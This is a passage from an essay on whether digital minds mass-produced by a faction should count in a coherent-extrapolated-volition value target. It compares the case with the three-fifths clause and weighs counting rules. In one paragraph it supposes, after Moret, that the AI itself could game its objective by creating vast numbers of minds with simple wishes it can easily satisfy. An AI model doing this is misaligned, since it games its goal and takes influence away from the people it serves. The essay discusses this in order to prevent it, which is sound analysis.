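Even if the faction succeeded and all its minds were happy, some philosophers would still object that it made them for its own ends. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that making an artificial person to serve our purposes does this, even if our purpose is for the person to live a free life, because we would still be imposing a purpose on someone else's life.

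This seems too strong, since people have children for many reasons, including their own happiness. Cholbi (2017) calls that case tricky for Kantian ethics and stresses that the rule concerns treating humanity *merely* as a means. Parents who wanted company can still love their child and let her choose her own life. A faction that gave its minds long lives and let them leave its cause might be in a similar position. But if a faction switches its minds off once they have been counted, it has used them for one purpose and has no further interest in them.

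Creating minds to gain weight in a shared value target is especially objectionable. The target includes people's wishes because those people matter. A faction that does this relies on the AI to treat its minds as people who matter, but the faction itself treats them as a way to get more weight.

Most of the philosophical work concerns servants. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, discusses Klara, an artificial friend in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. Klara is intelligent and content, and would give her life to improve even modestly the life of the girl she serves. Schwitzgebel thinks people shouldn't design persons like her, because someone with proper self-respect would put her own interests first when enough was at stake. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy.

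In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen argues the opposite, that it can be permissible to design robots that want to serve human ends. Bartlomiej Chomanski thinks that making servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral but that the criminal law shouldn't forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

A mind made to influence the value target has no work to do, so it may never serve anyone in the ordinary sense. But its wishes have to favour the faction until the AI has counted it. If the problem with Klara is that she gives her own interests too little importance, a mind designed to welcome deletion for a cause has the same problem in a more extreme form.

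### Is it wrong to design what a mind wants?

Shulman and Bostrom cite Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel for the worry that engineering a child's inclinations before birth might be wrong even if it were safe and the child turned out well. The parents would be controlling in detail what their child wants, by a method that bypasses the child's own mind and will. Parents ordinarily influence their children's values mostly by teaching and arguing, and a child can argue back.

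Shulman and Bostrom don't claim to settle the question, but they give two reasons why the worry may be weaker for digital minds. First, there may be no natural default. Parents can leave their child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a new mind some goals, so they might as well choose goals with good consequences. Second, an implanted inclination might conflict with an engineered child's deeper ones, leading her, for example, to sacrifice too much out of guilt about disappointing her parents. Engineers might be able to build a digital mind without this conflict, or make the added preference mild enough to leave the mind free to get on with its life.

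Both replies are more convincing for the minds Shulman and Bostrom describe, which would respect the rights of existing humans and otherwise do as they liked. A faction also has to choose some goals for its minds, but it will choose goals that benefit the faction. It would leave them little room for other goals, because its ideal recruit cares only about the cause.

Emulations do have default values, those of the person whose brain the faction scanned. Engineers who edit those values override them, and the old inclinations may survive the edit. A faction could avoid this problem by copying a sincere believer unchanged. Nobody would then have designed his values or bypassed his will. The objection would have to be about the faction's reasons for choosing him and about making a trillion copies of him.

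### What does consent show?

The faction's minds might all say they agreed to their treatment. Normally this would be strong evidence that the treatment is good for them, because people tend to refuse what is bad for them. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an arrangement is good for someone. If people accept 90% of good arrangements and 20% of bad ones, this person's acceptance should raise your estimate to about 82%. But if engineers have built a mind that accepts 99% of arrangements of either kind, its agreement is not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 50%.

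The same goes for a mind that is glad to exist. Its gladness may be real and pleasant, and a hedonist would count the pleasure as part of its welfare, but the gladness isn't independent evidence that the rest of its life is going well. Human gladness is imperfect evidence too, since evolution favoured people who wanted to live. But the faction gains if the mind is glad to exist, and it was able to choose whether the mind would be.

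Copying can undermine consent even without any engineering. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. If only one person in a million would agree to live for a day and then be deleted, that is still about 8,000 people, and the faction needs only one. Every copy would remember agreeing, but the original may have agreed partly because he expected to go home afterwards, which the copies can't do.

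Bostrom and Shulman therefore treat consent as necessary for some purposes but not sufficient. They tentatively propose that people should design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They add that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, particularly because a mind could be engineered to consent to misery. They don't think giving a mind specific motivations is generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be.

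A mind that spent one contented day in a data centre and didn't object to being switched off could meet both conditions. But Bostrom and Shulman also say we should prefer to create minds whose combined preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. A faction that wants to outvote everyone else creates minds because their preferences conflict with other people's, so it would go against this advice however happy the minds were.

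## Would a target shaped by such minds be legitimate?

Even if a faction treated its minds well, everyone else would have to live under a target that the faction had shaped by making them. We call a target legitimate if the people who must live under it have good reason to accept it, including those who would have chosen a different one. The standard should probably be higher than for a government, because nobody could escape the target by emigrating or change it at the next election.

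People might accept a target because a fair procedure produced it or because its results are good. A fair procedure can have terrible results, as in Yudkowsky's example of 80% of people voting to disenfranchise the other 20%. And a faction that cheated might bring about a kinder future than an honest count would have.

The case for CEV rests largely on procedure. In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her idealized wishes instead of Bob's. She needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who have no reason to prefer her wishes to Bob's unless they expect hers to be closer to their own. The obvious compromise is to include everyone. But the others would have no reason to accept a rule that lets Bob add a trillion copies of himself. If 8 billion existing people share the target equally with a trillion copies, each existing person's share falls to 1/126 of what it was.

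Bob might reply that his target is better for everyone. Perhaps it is, and people might one day be glad that he won. But every faction would say the same of its own target, and nobody could check these claims before the AI acted.

### What is wrong with bought weight?

The faction pays for its influence on the target, chooses what its minds want and decides how long they exist. Each of these is partly familiar, since donors pay for political campaigns, parents raise their children in a religion, and young children depend on their parents for everything. We still count the votes of people raised in a religion. But the faction has more control than parents do, because it can make as many supporters as it can afford and delete any who waver, while parents can have only a few children, who often rebel.

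This control weakens one of the main reasons for counting heads, that many people together may judge better than one. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how this can work. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of being right about a question. If 10,001 of them judge independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right, but if they are copies who always agree, the chance is still 51%. Real copies with different experiences might sometimes disagree, but a faction would choose minds that always agreed.

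People also need votes to defend their interests, and this reason does apply to copies, since each one has a life that can go well or badly. But a faction would choose minds that spend their influence on its cause instead of their own survival, so their votes would protect them less than one would expect from their numbers.

### The three-fifths clause

The US Constitution of 1787 gave slaveholding states extra power for the people they enslaved. It based a state's seats in the House of Representatives on its free population plus three-fifths of "all other Persons", meaning enslaved people. Commonplace's *Not “Three-Fifths of a Person”* explains that this was a rule for counting populations. It gave enslaved people no vote. Their states received the extra seats, and with them extra votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president.

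The historian Patrick Rael, in *A Compact for the Good of America?*, describes how each side argued against its own principles. Southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people in full toward representation, while northern delegates, some of whom hated slavery, wanted to leave them out. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021), a full count would have given the South six more seats in 1793, three of them for Virginia. Counting a larger fraction of enslaved people would have been worse for them because the extra seats would have strengthened the slaveholders.

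William Paterson of New Jersey asked why the national government should represent enslaved people when their own states didn't (National Park Service, *July 9, 1787*). A month later, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania moved to count only free inhabitants and lost, ten states to one (National Park Service, *August 8, 1787*).

James Madison's notes, in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), show that delegates also worried about incentives. Morris complained that a man who kidnapped Africans would get "more votes" than a Pennsylvanian who abhorred the practice. Luther Martin of Maryland argued that counting five enslaved people as three free ones would encourage the slave trade, but John Rutledge of South Carolina said he didn't see how it would.

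A rough calculation suggests that each had a point. From 1793, a state received one House seat for every 33,000 people, with each enslaved person counted as three-fifths of a person, so it took 55,000 enslaved people to add a seat. A planter who bought 100 people added 1/550 of a seat and shared the benefit with every other voter in the state. He almost certainly bought them for their labour. But a state government deciding whether to allow the trade could expect a real gain in power. A faction is more like the state than the planter, because it keeps all the weight its minds add.

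The clause substantially increased the South's share of seats in the House. Rael calculates that the South had 30 of the 65 seats (46%) in the first House, and would have had 18 of 44 (41%) without the clause. By 1793, slaveholding states had 47 representatives, compared with 33 without the clause, according to the online encyclopaedia BlackPast.

Many historians also think the clause made Thomas Jefferson president in 1800, when he beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65. Subtracting the votes that came from counting enslaved people gives Adams a win by 63 to 60. But Rosin (2018) argues in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824* that without the clause Congress would have set a different number of people per House seat. He projects a certain win for Adams with 27,000 people per seat, a 71–70 win for Jefferson with 28,000, and a tie with 29,000. The clause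 clearly gave the South an advantage, but it may not have decided that election.

The three-fifths clause is a better precedent for giving political weight to the wrong people than for creating people to gain it. Slaveholders exploited people mainly for their work, and those kidnapped from Africa did not owe their existence to slavery. The delegates also applied the fraction to direct taxes, so counting more people could cost a state money. Morris expected the government to rely on import duties instead, which would raise little from people who consumed only "physical subsistence and the rag that covers his nakedness". If he was right, people living at subsistence would add to their state's power but very little to its taxes.

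The most important difference is that the clause ignored what enslaved people wanted. If an AI had combined the idealized wishes of everyone in the United States in 1790, the enslaved would have opposed their owners, who would then have wanted them left out, just as slaveholders had to stop them from voting. CEV would count the copies' own wishes, so a faction would gain only by choosing minds whose wishes favour its cause. Formally, that looks fairer. John Quincy Adams, later president, could complain that the masters had "nearly a double share of representation", but a faction could answer that each of its minds has exactly one share, like everyone else.

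### Does the minds' poverty make the target worse?

Suppose two factions each make a trillion minds with the same values. One faction is rich and keeps its minds in comfort, while the other keeps its minds at subsistence. Both factions have gained the same influence over the target by the same method, so other people have as much reason to reject the target in one case as in the other. The poorer minds may have a serious complaint about how they live, but their poverty doesn't obviously give anyone else a further reason to reject the target.

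People once thought that poverty should disqualify human voters. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor men had no will of their own and would vote as their superiors told them. Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting until 1918. But the problem Blackstone described was dependence, and a secret ballot reduces that problem without taking away anyone's vote. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes would work like an exceptionally good secret ballot, because it would look at what a mind wants even if the mind is afraid to say it.

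A secret ballot wouldn't be enough for minds made by a faction. It protects a voter from a landlord who tries to override his will, but not from somebody who chose that will.

Poverty does affect the target, because it makes each mind cheaper. In the earlier contest, a faction facing a generous rival gained 5.5 points of weight by keeping its minds at subsistence. If nobody should profit from mistreating others, the faction has no right to those points. But without them, it would still have nearly half of the target, and it bought all of that share too.

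### Would idealization correct the effects of poverty?

Poverty might also change what the minds want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form, usually without noticing, because better options are out of reach. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished forming such preferences from deliberately learning to want less.

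The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptive preferences can hide severe deprivation, because people with very hard lives may stop wishing for things they have no hope of getting. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which about 48% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were a particularly deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't think of their situation as unjust until they learned about their rights from a government programme. Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, instead of relying on what people already want.

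CEV should handle many of these cases well. An AI that extrapolated the fox's wishes would account for the grapes being sweet. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they learned more, and CEV is supposed to do this for everyone on a larger scale. Suppose a faction keeps a copied lawyer alone for ten years and she stops wishing for company. With full knowledge of herself and of other lives, she would probably want company again, and she might turn against the faction. A mind that runs for only a day hardly has time to adapt to its conditions.

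Idealization would have much less effect on values that engineers build in from the start. Yudkowsky's Fred stops wanting box A once he knows that the diamond is in box B. But a mind built to want box A for its own sake could learn everything about both boxes and the engineers and still want box A. Likewise, a mind built to want the faction's victory for its own sake could stay loyal. This wouldn't show that the extrapolation had gone wrong, since humans don't stop loving their children when they learn how evolution produced that love.

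A copied believer is somewhere in between. If his loyalty rests on a factual mistake, learning more should end that loyalty, so the faction would look for someone who would stay loyal after learning more. It would have trouble identifying such a person without a superintelligence of its own, but it could test volunteers by arguing with them for years and reject those who changed their minds.

So idealization would probably correct much of poverty's effect on a mind's wishes, but little of the faction's influence in choosing those wishes. A target could go through every step of CEV and still mostly reflect the values one sponsor chose.

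### Why count them anyway?

The strongest reason to count the minds is that they did nothing wrong. A child whose parents had her only to qualify for a tax break has the same rights as any other child. Shulman and Bostrom propose a general rule, the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination. Under this rule, two beings that have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, have the same moral status.

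Suppose a woman makes one copy of herself out of curiosity, and a faction makes an identical copy to gain influence over the value target. The two copies matter equally. If the extrapolation base includes the first because she matters, it seems arbitrary to leave out the second. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used arguments for privileging their own kind to justify terrible oppression.

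However, equal moral status doesn't always require equal political power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society might limit the power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, to discourage the practice and reduce the damage. They also suggest asking whether we would accept a similar rule for humans. If people could duplicate themselves overnight, we would probably want such a limit, perhaps making the copies share their creator's vote. But their example assumes the copying was illegal. If nobody had banned it, the faction could complain that the rules had changed after it acted.

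A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* raised a different objection to excluding Dr. Evil's copies. Defining the base by the population in 2000 would favour groups that had grown quickly since 1900, and using the population in 1900 would raise the same problem for the century before. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's gain is less legitimate than all the earlier ones.

Another commenter, Gunnar_Zarncke, replied that Dr. Evil increased his numbers on purpose. A third, Jiro, pointed out that groups have also deliberately increased their share of the population by killing their rivals. Jiro's example was Rome's destruction of Carthage, which nobody proposes to make up for by adding a few million Carthaginians to the base. Gunnar_Zarncke answered that the Romans weren't trying to influence CEV and that very old wrongs lapse. He compared CEV to an inheritance. An heir who murders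 another heir after the owner dies usually loses his share, and children born to an heir after the owner dies split their parent's portion instead of each receiving a full one.

Intention can't be the whole answer. Some human parents have large families partly because they want their nation or religion to be stronger, and we don't give their children smaller votes. Intention also gives the wrong result for the law firm whose copied lawyers add weight by accident, since those copies reduce everyone else's share as much as copies made on purpose.

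A better reply, because it doesn't depend on earlier population gains being fair, is that a counting rule can only affect what people do in the future. Excluding Dr. Evil's copies might discourage him from making them, but adjusting for Carthage wouldn't save any Carthaginians. Another difference is that earlier groups grew over generations and couldn't determine their descendants' opinions, while Dr. Evil could outnumber humanity within a week.

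### Reward the exploiter or silence the exploited?

If the AI counts the minds' values toward the target, it rewards whoever exploited them, but leaving them out denies a say to those with perhaps the strongest complaint about the system.

Counting each mind as a fraction of a person doesn't solve this. The following figures are new and assume Dr. Evil's trillion copies and 8 billion incumbents.

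| How much each copy counts | Dr. Evil's share |
|---|---|
| In full | 99.2% |
| Three-fifths | 98.7% |
| One hundredth | 55.6% |
| Not at all | 0% |

If each copy counted as one hundredth of a person, the copies would still have a majority, and each would have good reason to feel insulted. If Dr. Evil expected this lower weighting, he could make more copies to offset it.

The dilemma would rarely arise if everyone believed in advance that minds made to influence the target wouldn't count. Few factions would then make them, so few minds would have to be denied a say. But once a trillion such people existed and asked to be heard, it would be hard to refuse them. A faction that foresaw this might make them anyway and rely on everyone else's sympathy.

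American history shows one way to stop exploiters from gaining influence through the people they exploit. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment counted formerly enslaved people in full toward a state's representation in Congress. Southern states later stopped almost all Black citizens from voting, so white southerners gained even more from the full count than slaveholders had gained from the three-fifths count. The amendment called for reducing a state's representation if it denied men the vote, but Congress never enforced that part.

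Enforcing it would have taken power from the oppressors without suggesting that their victims deserved less. A similar rule for digital minds might give them weight once they were free of their faction. But emancipation works less well here, because formerly enslaved people had wishes of their own that their owners had suppressed. A mind built to want the faction's victory might use its freedom to vote for the faction.

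### Could the AI protect them without giving them weight?

One option is to protect the minds' welfare but leave their wishes out of the target. The AI would give them decent lives and prevent anyone from torturing or deleting them, but they would have no influence over, say, which religion should fill the galaxy. We already treat children and foreign visitors rather like this, though the comparison is imperfect because children grow up and visitors can usually vote at home.

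This would remove the reward for a faction that wants weight in the target. But if the faction wants a galaxy full of believers, guaranteeing a long and happy life to every believer it makes would give it part of what it wants. The AI would also need to limit further copying, or the guarantee could use up everyone else's resources. The guarantee is easier to keep if the minds can wait. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AIs so that society can later compensate them for safety restrictions it placed on them, and the same approach could work here.

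A more serious objection is that people without a say tend to be overlooked. In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women didn't need the vote because their fathers and husbands shared their interests. Women had good reason to doubt this, and digital minds might have even less reason to trust humans.

Yudkowsky replied that a base of only humans would protect animals if people wanted that on reflection, and that a minority might be enough. In Arbital's account, someone who cares about animals can use part of her influence to protect them. Most people presumably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a few who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. If animals were included in the base, Arbital's worst case is that they would outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

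Arbital adds that animals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out, so a political agreement doesn't need to include them. That argument doesn't apply to digital minds, who could object, organise and perhaps refuse to cooperate.

Yudkowsky himself describes how this protection could fail, under the name of the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of humanity would, even after full reflection, choose a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. They would enjoy being masters so much that the other 10% couldn't outweigh them, however strongly they objected. If the AI's builders were in that 10%, they would have little reason to carry out everyone else's wishes. Arbital suggests a check with three stages:

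1. The AI works out a target from everyone's idealized wishes.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can accept or reject the target but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI calculates a second target. This leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this one too, the AI shuts down safely.

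The idea is that people who think it is fine to impose their will on others can't fairly complain when others exclude them. The check could help digital minds outside the base if the contributors cared about them. It might also defeat Dr. Evil, since his copies would presumably fail the test in the third stage.

But a richer or subtler faction could get around it. Contributors' votes depend on how much they contribute, so a faction with a trillion units of money could spend some of it on the project and buy a large say in the veto. The test in the third stage removes only people who don't care about others, so a believer who would impose his religion on everyone for the good of their souls might pass. Other people would also have to accept that a small group could reject the target chosen by humanity, though a veto is less alarming than the power to write the target.

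If the incumbents might be selfish, the minds would be safer if the builders wrote a guarantee into the AI before it extrapolated anyone's values. This is close to Nussbaum's answer to adaptive preferences, but it is also the sort of fixed rule Yudkowsky hoped to avoid, because the builders might get it wrong. A short rule against torture seems worth that risk, but a detailed list of what makes a digital life good might not be.

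### Should every sentient being be in the base?

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret argues that sentient beings, meaning those able to have good or bad experiences, themselves need to be in the group whose wishes set the target. His alternative, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, would follow what all sentient beings, including animals and digital minds, would agree that they wanted under ideal conditions.

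Moret asks us to imagine a version of CEV that extrapolates only men's volition. Men might, on reflection, give women's interests equal weight, but we would still reject this version because they might not, and women would suffer the consequences. He thinks the risk is greater when humans decide for everyone else, given how they treat farmed animals. Digital minds are especially vulnerable because they are easy to copy and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. If a human-only target neglected them, the resulting suffering could far exceed any in Earth's history.

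The proposal might seem undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against including animals. Moret replies that this objection assumes only humans are entitled to representation. He appeals to the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented in it. An AI that reshaped the world would affect every sentient being.

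Moret also anticipates that the AI itself could use a version of Dr. Evil's trick. If it had to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted, it could create enormous numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those wishes. He would therefore have it act at each moment on the wishes of the beings who exist then. They would decide which new minds to create, knowing that the new minds' wishes would later count too.

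This should stop the AI from filling its own electorate, but it wouldn't stop a faction that made its minds before the AI started. If animals aren't counted, a trillion copies would dominate the base on the first day and could decide which minds came next. Moret would also include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so a faction could use much simpler and cheaper minds than human emulations.

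Moret argues that there are strong reasons for including animals and digital minds, but he doesn't claim that his proposal is best all things considered. Other reasons could outweigh these. For example, an AI might create many digital minds and then fail to recognise their suffering, or opponents might react so strongly that animals and digital minds ended up worse off.

A narrower reading of the all-affected principle, which goes beyond Moret's argument, would match influence to what each being has at stake. A digital mind has the most at stake in whether it is deleted, so it should have a large say in that. It doesn't gain a special stake in which religion fills the galaxy just because a faction made it care. This reading would give the minds influence over their own treatment without giving their faction control of everything else. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes affect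 a mind's own life and which matter only to the faction's cause, and a faction could make that harder by creating minds that would be miserable if its cause failed.

### Would well-kept minds be any less of a problem?

Treating the minds well would prevent one terrible wrong, but it would barely increase other people's influence. In the earlier contest between two equal factions, the incumbents had about 0.4% of the weight if both factions were thrifty and 0.5% if both were generous. A person who had lost nearly all influence over the future would have little reason to accept that loss just because the minds that outvoted her were comfortable.

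A bad target might even be harder to resist if the minds that shaped it were comfortable. An election is easier to challenge when the voters are obviously prisoners than when they are cheerful and say they support the result.

Freedom would strengthen the case for counting these minds more than comfort would. If they lived for decades, met people who disagreed with them and could leave the faction without losing their homes, some would change their views, and the rest would be more like adults who had kept their parents' religion. The case for counting them would then be much stronger. A faction that wanted only influence over the target would be reluctant to allow this, unless it had already chosen minds that were very unlikely to leave.

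Shulman and Bostrom themselves suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have high welfare and want to protect an arrangement that is good for both humans and digital minds. A faction would use much the same method, creating minds in bulk and choosing their values to secure a political result. But the existing population could debate and agree to this arrangement before anyone made the minds, so the new majority would carry out the incumbents' decision instead of taking it away from them. That would answer the incumbents' complaint but not the minds' own, since they would still have to live with values that other people had chosen for them.

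## Which rules would remove the pressure?

A faction keeps its minds at subsistence because it gains weight by making more minds, not by making them comfortable. A rule could change this by not counting new minds, making them share weight, limiting how many anyone can make, or requiring that each has a decent life. Ideally, the rule would be enforceable, remove the gain from making minds, and protect existing minds and treat them fairly. These aims can conflict. For example, not counting new minds removes the gain most directly, but it also leaves a faction with no use for the minds it has already made.

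### Counting only minds that existed on a set date

The simplest rule is a cut-off date. It works very differently depending on whether the date is in the future or the past.

Suppose governments agree in 2030 that the AI will count every mind that exists on 1 January 2035 at its full weight, even one made the day before, and ignore any made later. Every faction has five years to save up and a strong reason to spend everything before the deadline. Computers tend to get cheaper, so the factions would probably wait until the last few weeks and then bid against one another for hardware. Most of the minds would live for a few days, and their makers could switch them off on 2 January.

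If governments instead agree in 2030 to count only minds that existed on 1 January 2025, the agreement gives nobody a reason to rush to make new ones, because a new mind would add no weight however little it cost. People might still rush if they expected a cut-off before anyone announced it, so the date should be earlier than the first rumours. A reader of the Dr. Evil story suggested 2004, when the idea of CEV first appeared, because nobody could have tried to exploit it before then. That rule would exclude everyone now under about 22, more than a third of humanity.

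The obvious objection to a cut-off date is that any date is arbitrary. Voting ages are arbitrary too, but someone too young for one election can vote in the next, and CEV may only start once. There are about 130 million births a year, so if the AI starts 20 years after the cut-off, about 2.6 billion people born in between will have no weight in CEV.

Applying the date only to digital minds would treat people differently because of what they are made of. To avoid this, one forum contributor proposes a test under which new minds would count if making them is at least as slow, as expensive and as unpredictable in its political results as raising a child to the age of 18. This test excludes minds made in bulk for a cause without needing a special exemption for human children.

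A cut-off date also doesn't stop a faction from gaining weight by killing its opponents, as another reader pointed out. The faction gains most if the AI counts only survivors, and much less if the AI can also count people who were alive on that date but have since died, by working out their wishes from what they left behind.

A cut-off date does not protect minds that have already been made, and leaving them out may wrong them even if someone else looks after them. The rule is fairly easy to enforce if the date falls before anyone had made a digital mind, because the AI can then reject any digital mind's claim to have existed by then, even if its file carries a false date. The exception is a person who was alive on the date and uploaded later. She would presumably keep her place in the value target, and someone would have to decide what happens if she makes a thousand copies of herself.

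### One share between all the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If someone with a weight of 1 makes n copies, each of the n + 1 minds has a weight of 1/(n + 1), and together they still have 1. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would have one share among 8 billion, the same as he had alone, so he would gain no voting power even if copying were free.

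*Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion of how democracy might work among emulations, includes a broader version of this rule. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", divides their voting power with it. Total voting power never changes, so if copies agree with their originals, the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

If a rule that divides a vote among copies also applied to humans, children would presumably count as copies, and votes would be inherited something like a family estate. Suppose parents pass all their voting weight to their children in equal parts. An only child of two only children ends up with the weight of four grandparents. Someone who is one of nine children, and whose parents were each one of nine, gets 4/81, or about 0.05, so the only child has 81 times as much influence.

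Another forum contributor proposes creating new weight in the shared target only at birth. An upload would inherit the person's weight, and any copies would have to split it or agree on how to use it. Identical twins would each get a full share. That seems right, since nobody proposes that twins should share a vote, and twins can't be produced in bulk to gain influence.

Making copies share one vote is reasonable if they were made yesterday, but less fair if they have lived apart for thirty years and become as different as siblings. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* would give each copy its own vote after a waiting period, and another noted that children already wait 18 years to vote. Others replied that a faction could design minds that never diverge from the original, and that any test of divergence would be easy to cheat. If a government decided how each copy must differ from its maker,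 it might as well abolish voting and set the policy itself.

Waiting periods also work only while they are expensive. The following calculation is new but uses the earlier invented figures: $1 to copy a mind, $1,000 a year to run it, a budget of $1 trillion, and 8 billion incumbents.

| How the minds spend 18 years | Cost per mind | Minds made | Faction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At normal speed | $18,001 | 56 million | 0.7% |
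| At a thousandth of normal speed | $19 | 53 billion | 87% |
| At normal speed, on hardware a thousand times cheaper | $19 | 53 billion | 87% |

The slowed minds would experience less than a week in those 18 years. A rule could require 18 years of experience as well as 18 calendar years, but this would not help once hardware became cheap.

A bigger gap in the sharing rule is that it covers only copies, and a mind built from scratch has no original to share with. A faction could make a trillion new minds with different memories and personalities but the same loyalty to its cause, and each would have a full share.

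We could close that gap by making everyone who creates any kind of mind share their weight with it. Dr. Evil would be back to one share, but people could then sell their weight. A faction could pay 5 billion people $100 each to act as the official creators of 99 loyal minds apiece. At $1 per mind, this would cost $995 billion in total. Each creator would keep 1% of a share, and the faction's minds would have 62% of the total weight. The safest way to prevent such sales is to give newly designed minds no weight, which amounts to a cut-off date.

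### How similar is too similar?

A rule about copies also has to identify them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, opens with an imaginary AI agent that makes seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. We could count one agent because they are all the same model, count seventeen because seventeen are running, or group them by their goals. Behaviour doesn't reliably show which instances share a goal, and nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough to check.

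A faction could exploit any of these methods. If the AI counted instances, the faction would run more of them. If it counted models, the faction would train many slightly different ones.

Several readers of the Dr. Evil story proposed a sliding scale, on which a mind counts for less the more it resembles others. Here is one way to write this:

weight of a mind = 1 ÷ (sum of its similarities to every mind in the base, including itself)

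Similarity runs from 0 for minds with nothing in common to 1 for identical minds. A trillion identical copies each have a similarity of 1 to all the others, so each has a trillionth of a share and together they have one share.

But this also penalises ordinary people for agreeing. One reader compared it to an election with one vote for each party, in which a handful of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Another worried that each of the great religions might count as a single person, while the insane would count heavily because nobody thinks like them. Under the formula, a billion believers with a similarity of only 0.1 to one another and 0 to everyone else count as ten people.

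We could ignore any similarity below that of identical twins. Ordinary believers would then keep their full weight, but the faction would make minds just different enough to escape the discount. If each of these minds cost $1,000, a trillion dollars would buy a billion of them and 11% of the weight, compared with 99.2% for simple copies at $1 each. That is a large improvement, but it would last only while variety stayed expensive. The minds might have more interesting lives because the faction had to vary their experiences, but it could also satisfy the rule by making them suffer in different ways.

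Another possible rule is to measure computation instead of counting minds. Shiller notes that individuals are hard to count when people can clone or fork them, and that measuring the computation they perform avoids this problem. One reader would weight each mind by the computation it will do in the future. Splitting the same computing power among more minds would then add no influence, nor would archiving minds that never run.

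But weight would go to whoever could buy computers. If running a digital mind costs $1,000 a year, a faction with $1 trillion can buy a billion years of thought. If the 8 billion incumbents have an average of 40 years left, they have 320 billion years in total, and the faction gets 0.3% of the weight. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, the faction would get 76%.

The most radical proposal is to count every human mind that could exist, whether or not anyone has made it. Making a mind would then not change the target, because the AI would already have counted it. But somebody would have to define which possible minds are human, perhaps by their distance from a typical example. Whoever chose the example could choose the result, and if the AI averaged existing people to find it, Dr. Evil's copies would dominate the average. Also, for every possible mind, another possible mind wants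 the opposite, so their wishes might cancel out.

### Letting a first extrapolation set the weights

The builders may not need to solve these problems themselves. In one forum proposal, the AI first works out how a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers would weight everyone if they knew more and thought faster. It then uses those weights to extrapolate humanity's values. The philosophers would presumably decide to treat a trillion Dr. Evils as one person.

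Making more minds would not enlarge the group of philosophers, because its members are already known. But someone would have to choose them. Some readers objected that a small group would now be deciding the morality of the future, which CEV was supposed to prevent, and that the power to make exceptions could amount to the power to write the target.

The proposer replied that a small group has to build the AI anyway, and that this group would decide only what is fair. People can often see that an arrangement would suit them but be unfair to someone else. The AI could use the group's judgement of fairness and ignore what its members wanted for themselves. Finding a few people who care about fairness is also much easier than writing down everything humanity values.

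It might even be possible to consult everyone about fairness. The argument is that Dr. Evil's copies wouldn't care what was fair, so they would have no influence on the weights. But a sufficiently evil copy might sincerely think his own rule was fair, and a religious faction could even more easily find someone to copy who honestly thought their faith deserved to win.

A selected group avoids that problem, but its conclusions could still be unwelcome. The philosophers might decide on reflection that each copy counts as much as anyone else, and Dr. Evil would still get his 99.2%. Some people would say we should accept this as the right answer. A faction that expected this conclusion would start making minds, so the builders would have to announce the weights well in advance to discourage anyone from doing so.

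For the same reason, the AI can't safely wait to set the weights until it has combined everyone's wishes. One reader imagined an AI that promised to destroy the copies of anyone who cloned himself a trillion times. The reply was that an AI already acting for a base that is 99% Dr. Evil would have no reason to make such a promise.

### Permits and bonds

All of these rules change how the AI counts minds. Bostrom and Shulman think that if we keep counting every mind equally, we will have to limit how many anyone can make.

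Shulman and Bostrom think we would probably limit human reproduction if people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Society might ration permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair, even though limits on reproduction sound oppressive.

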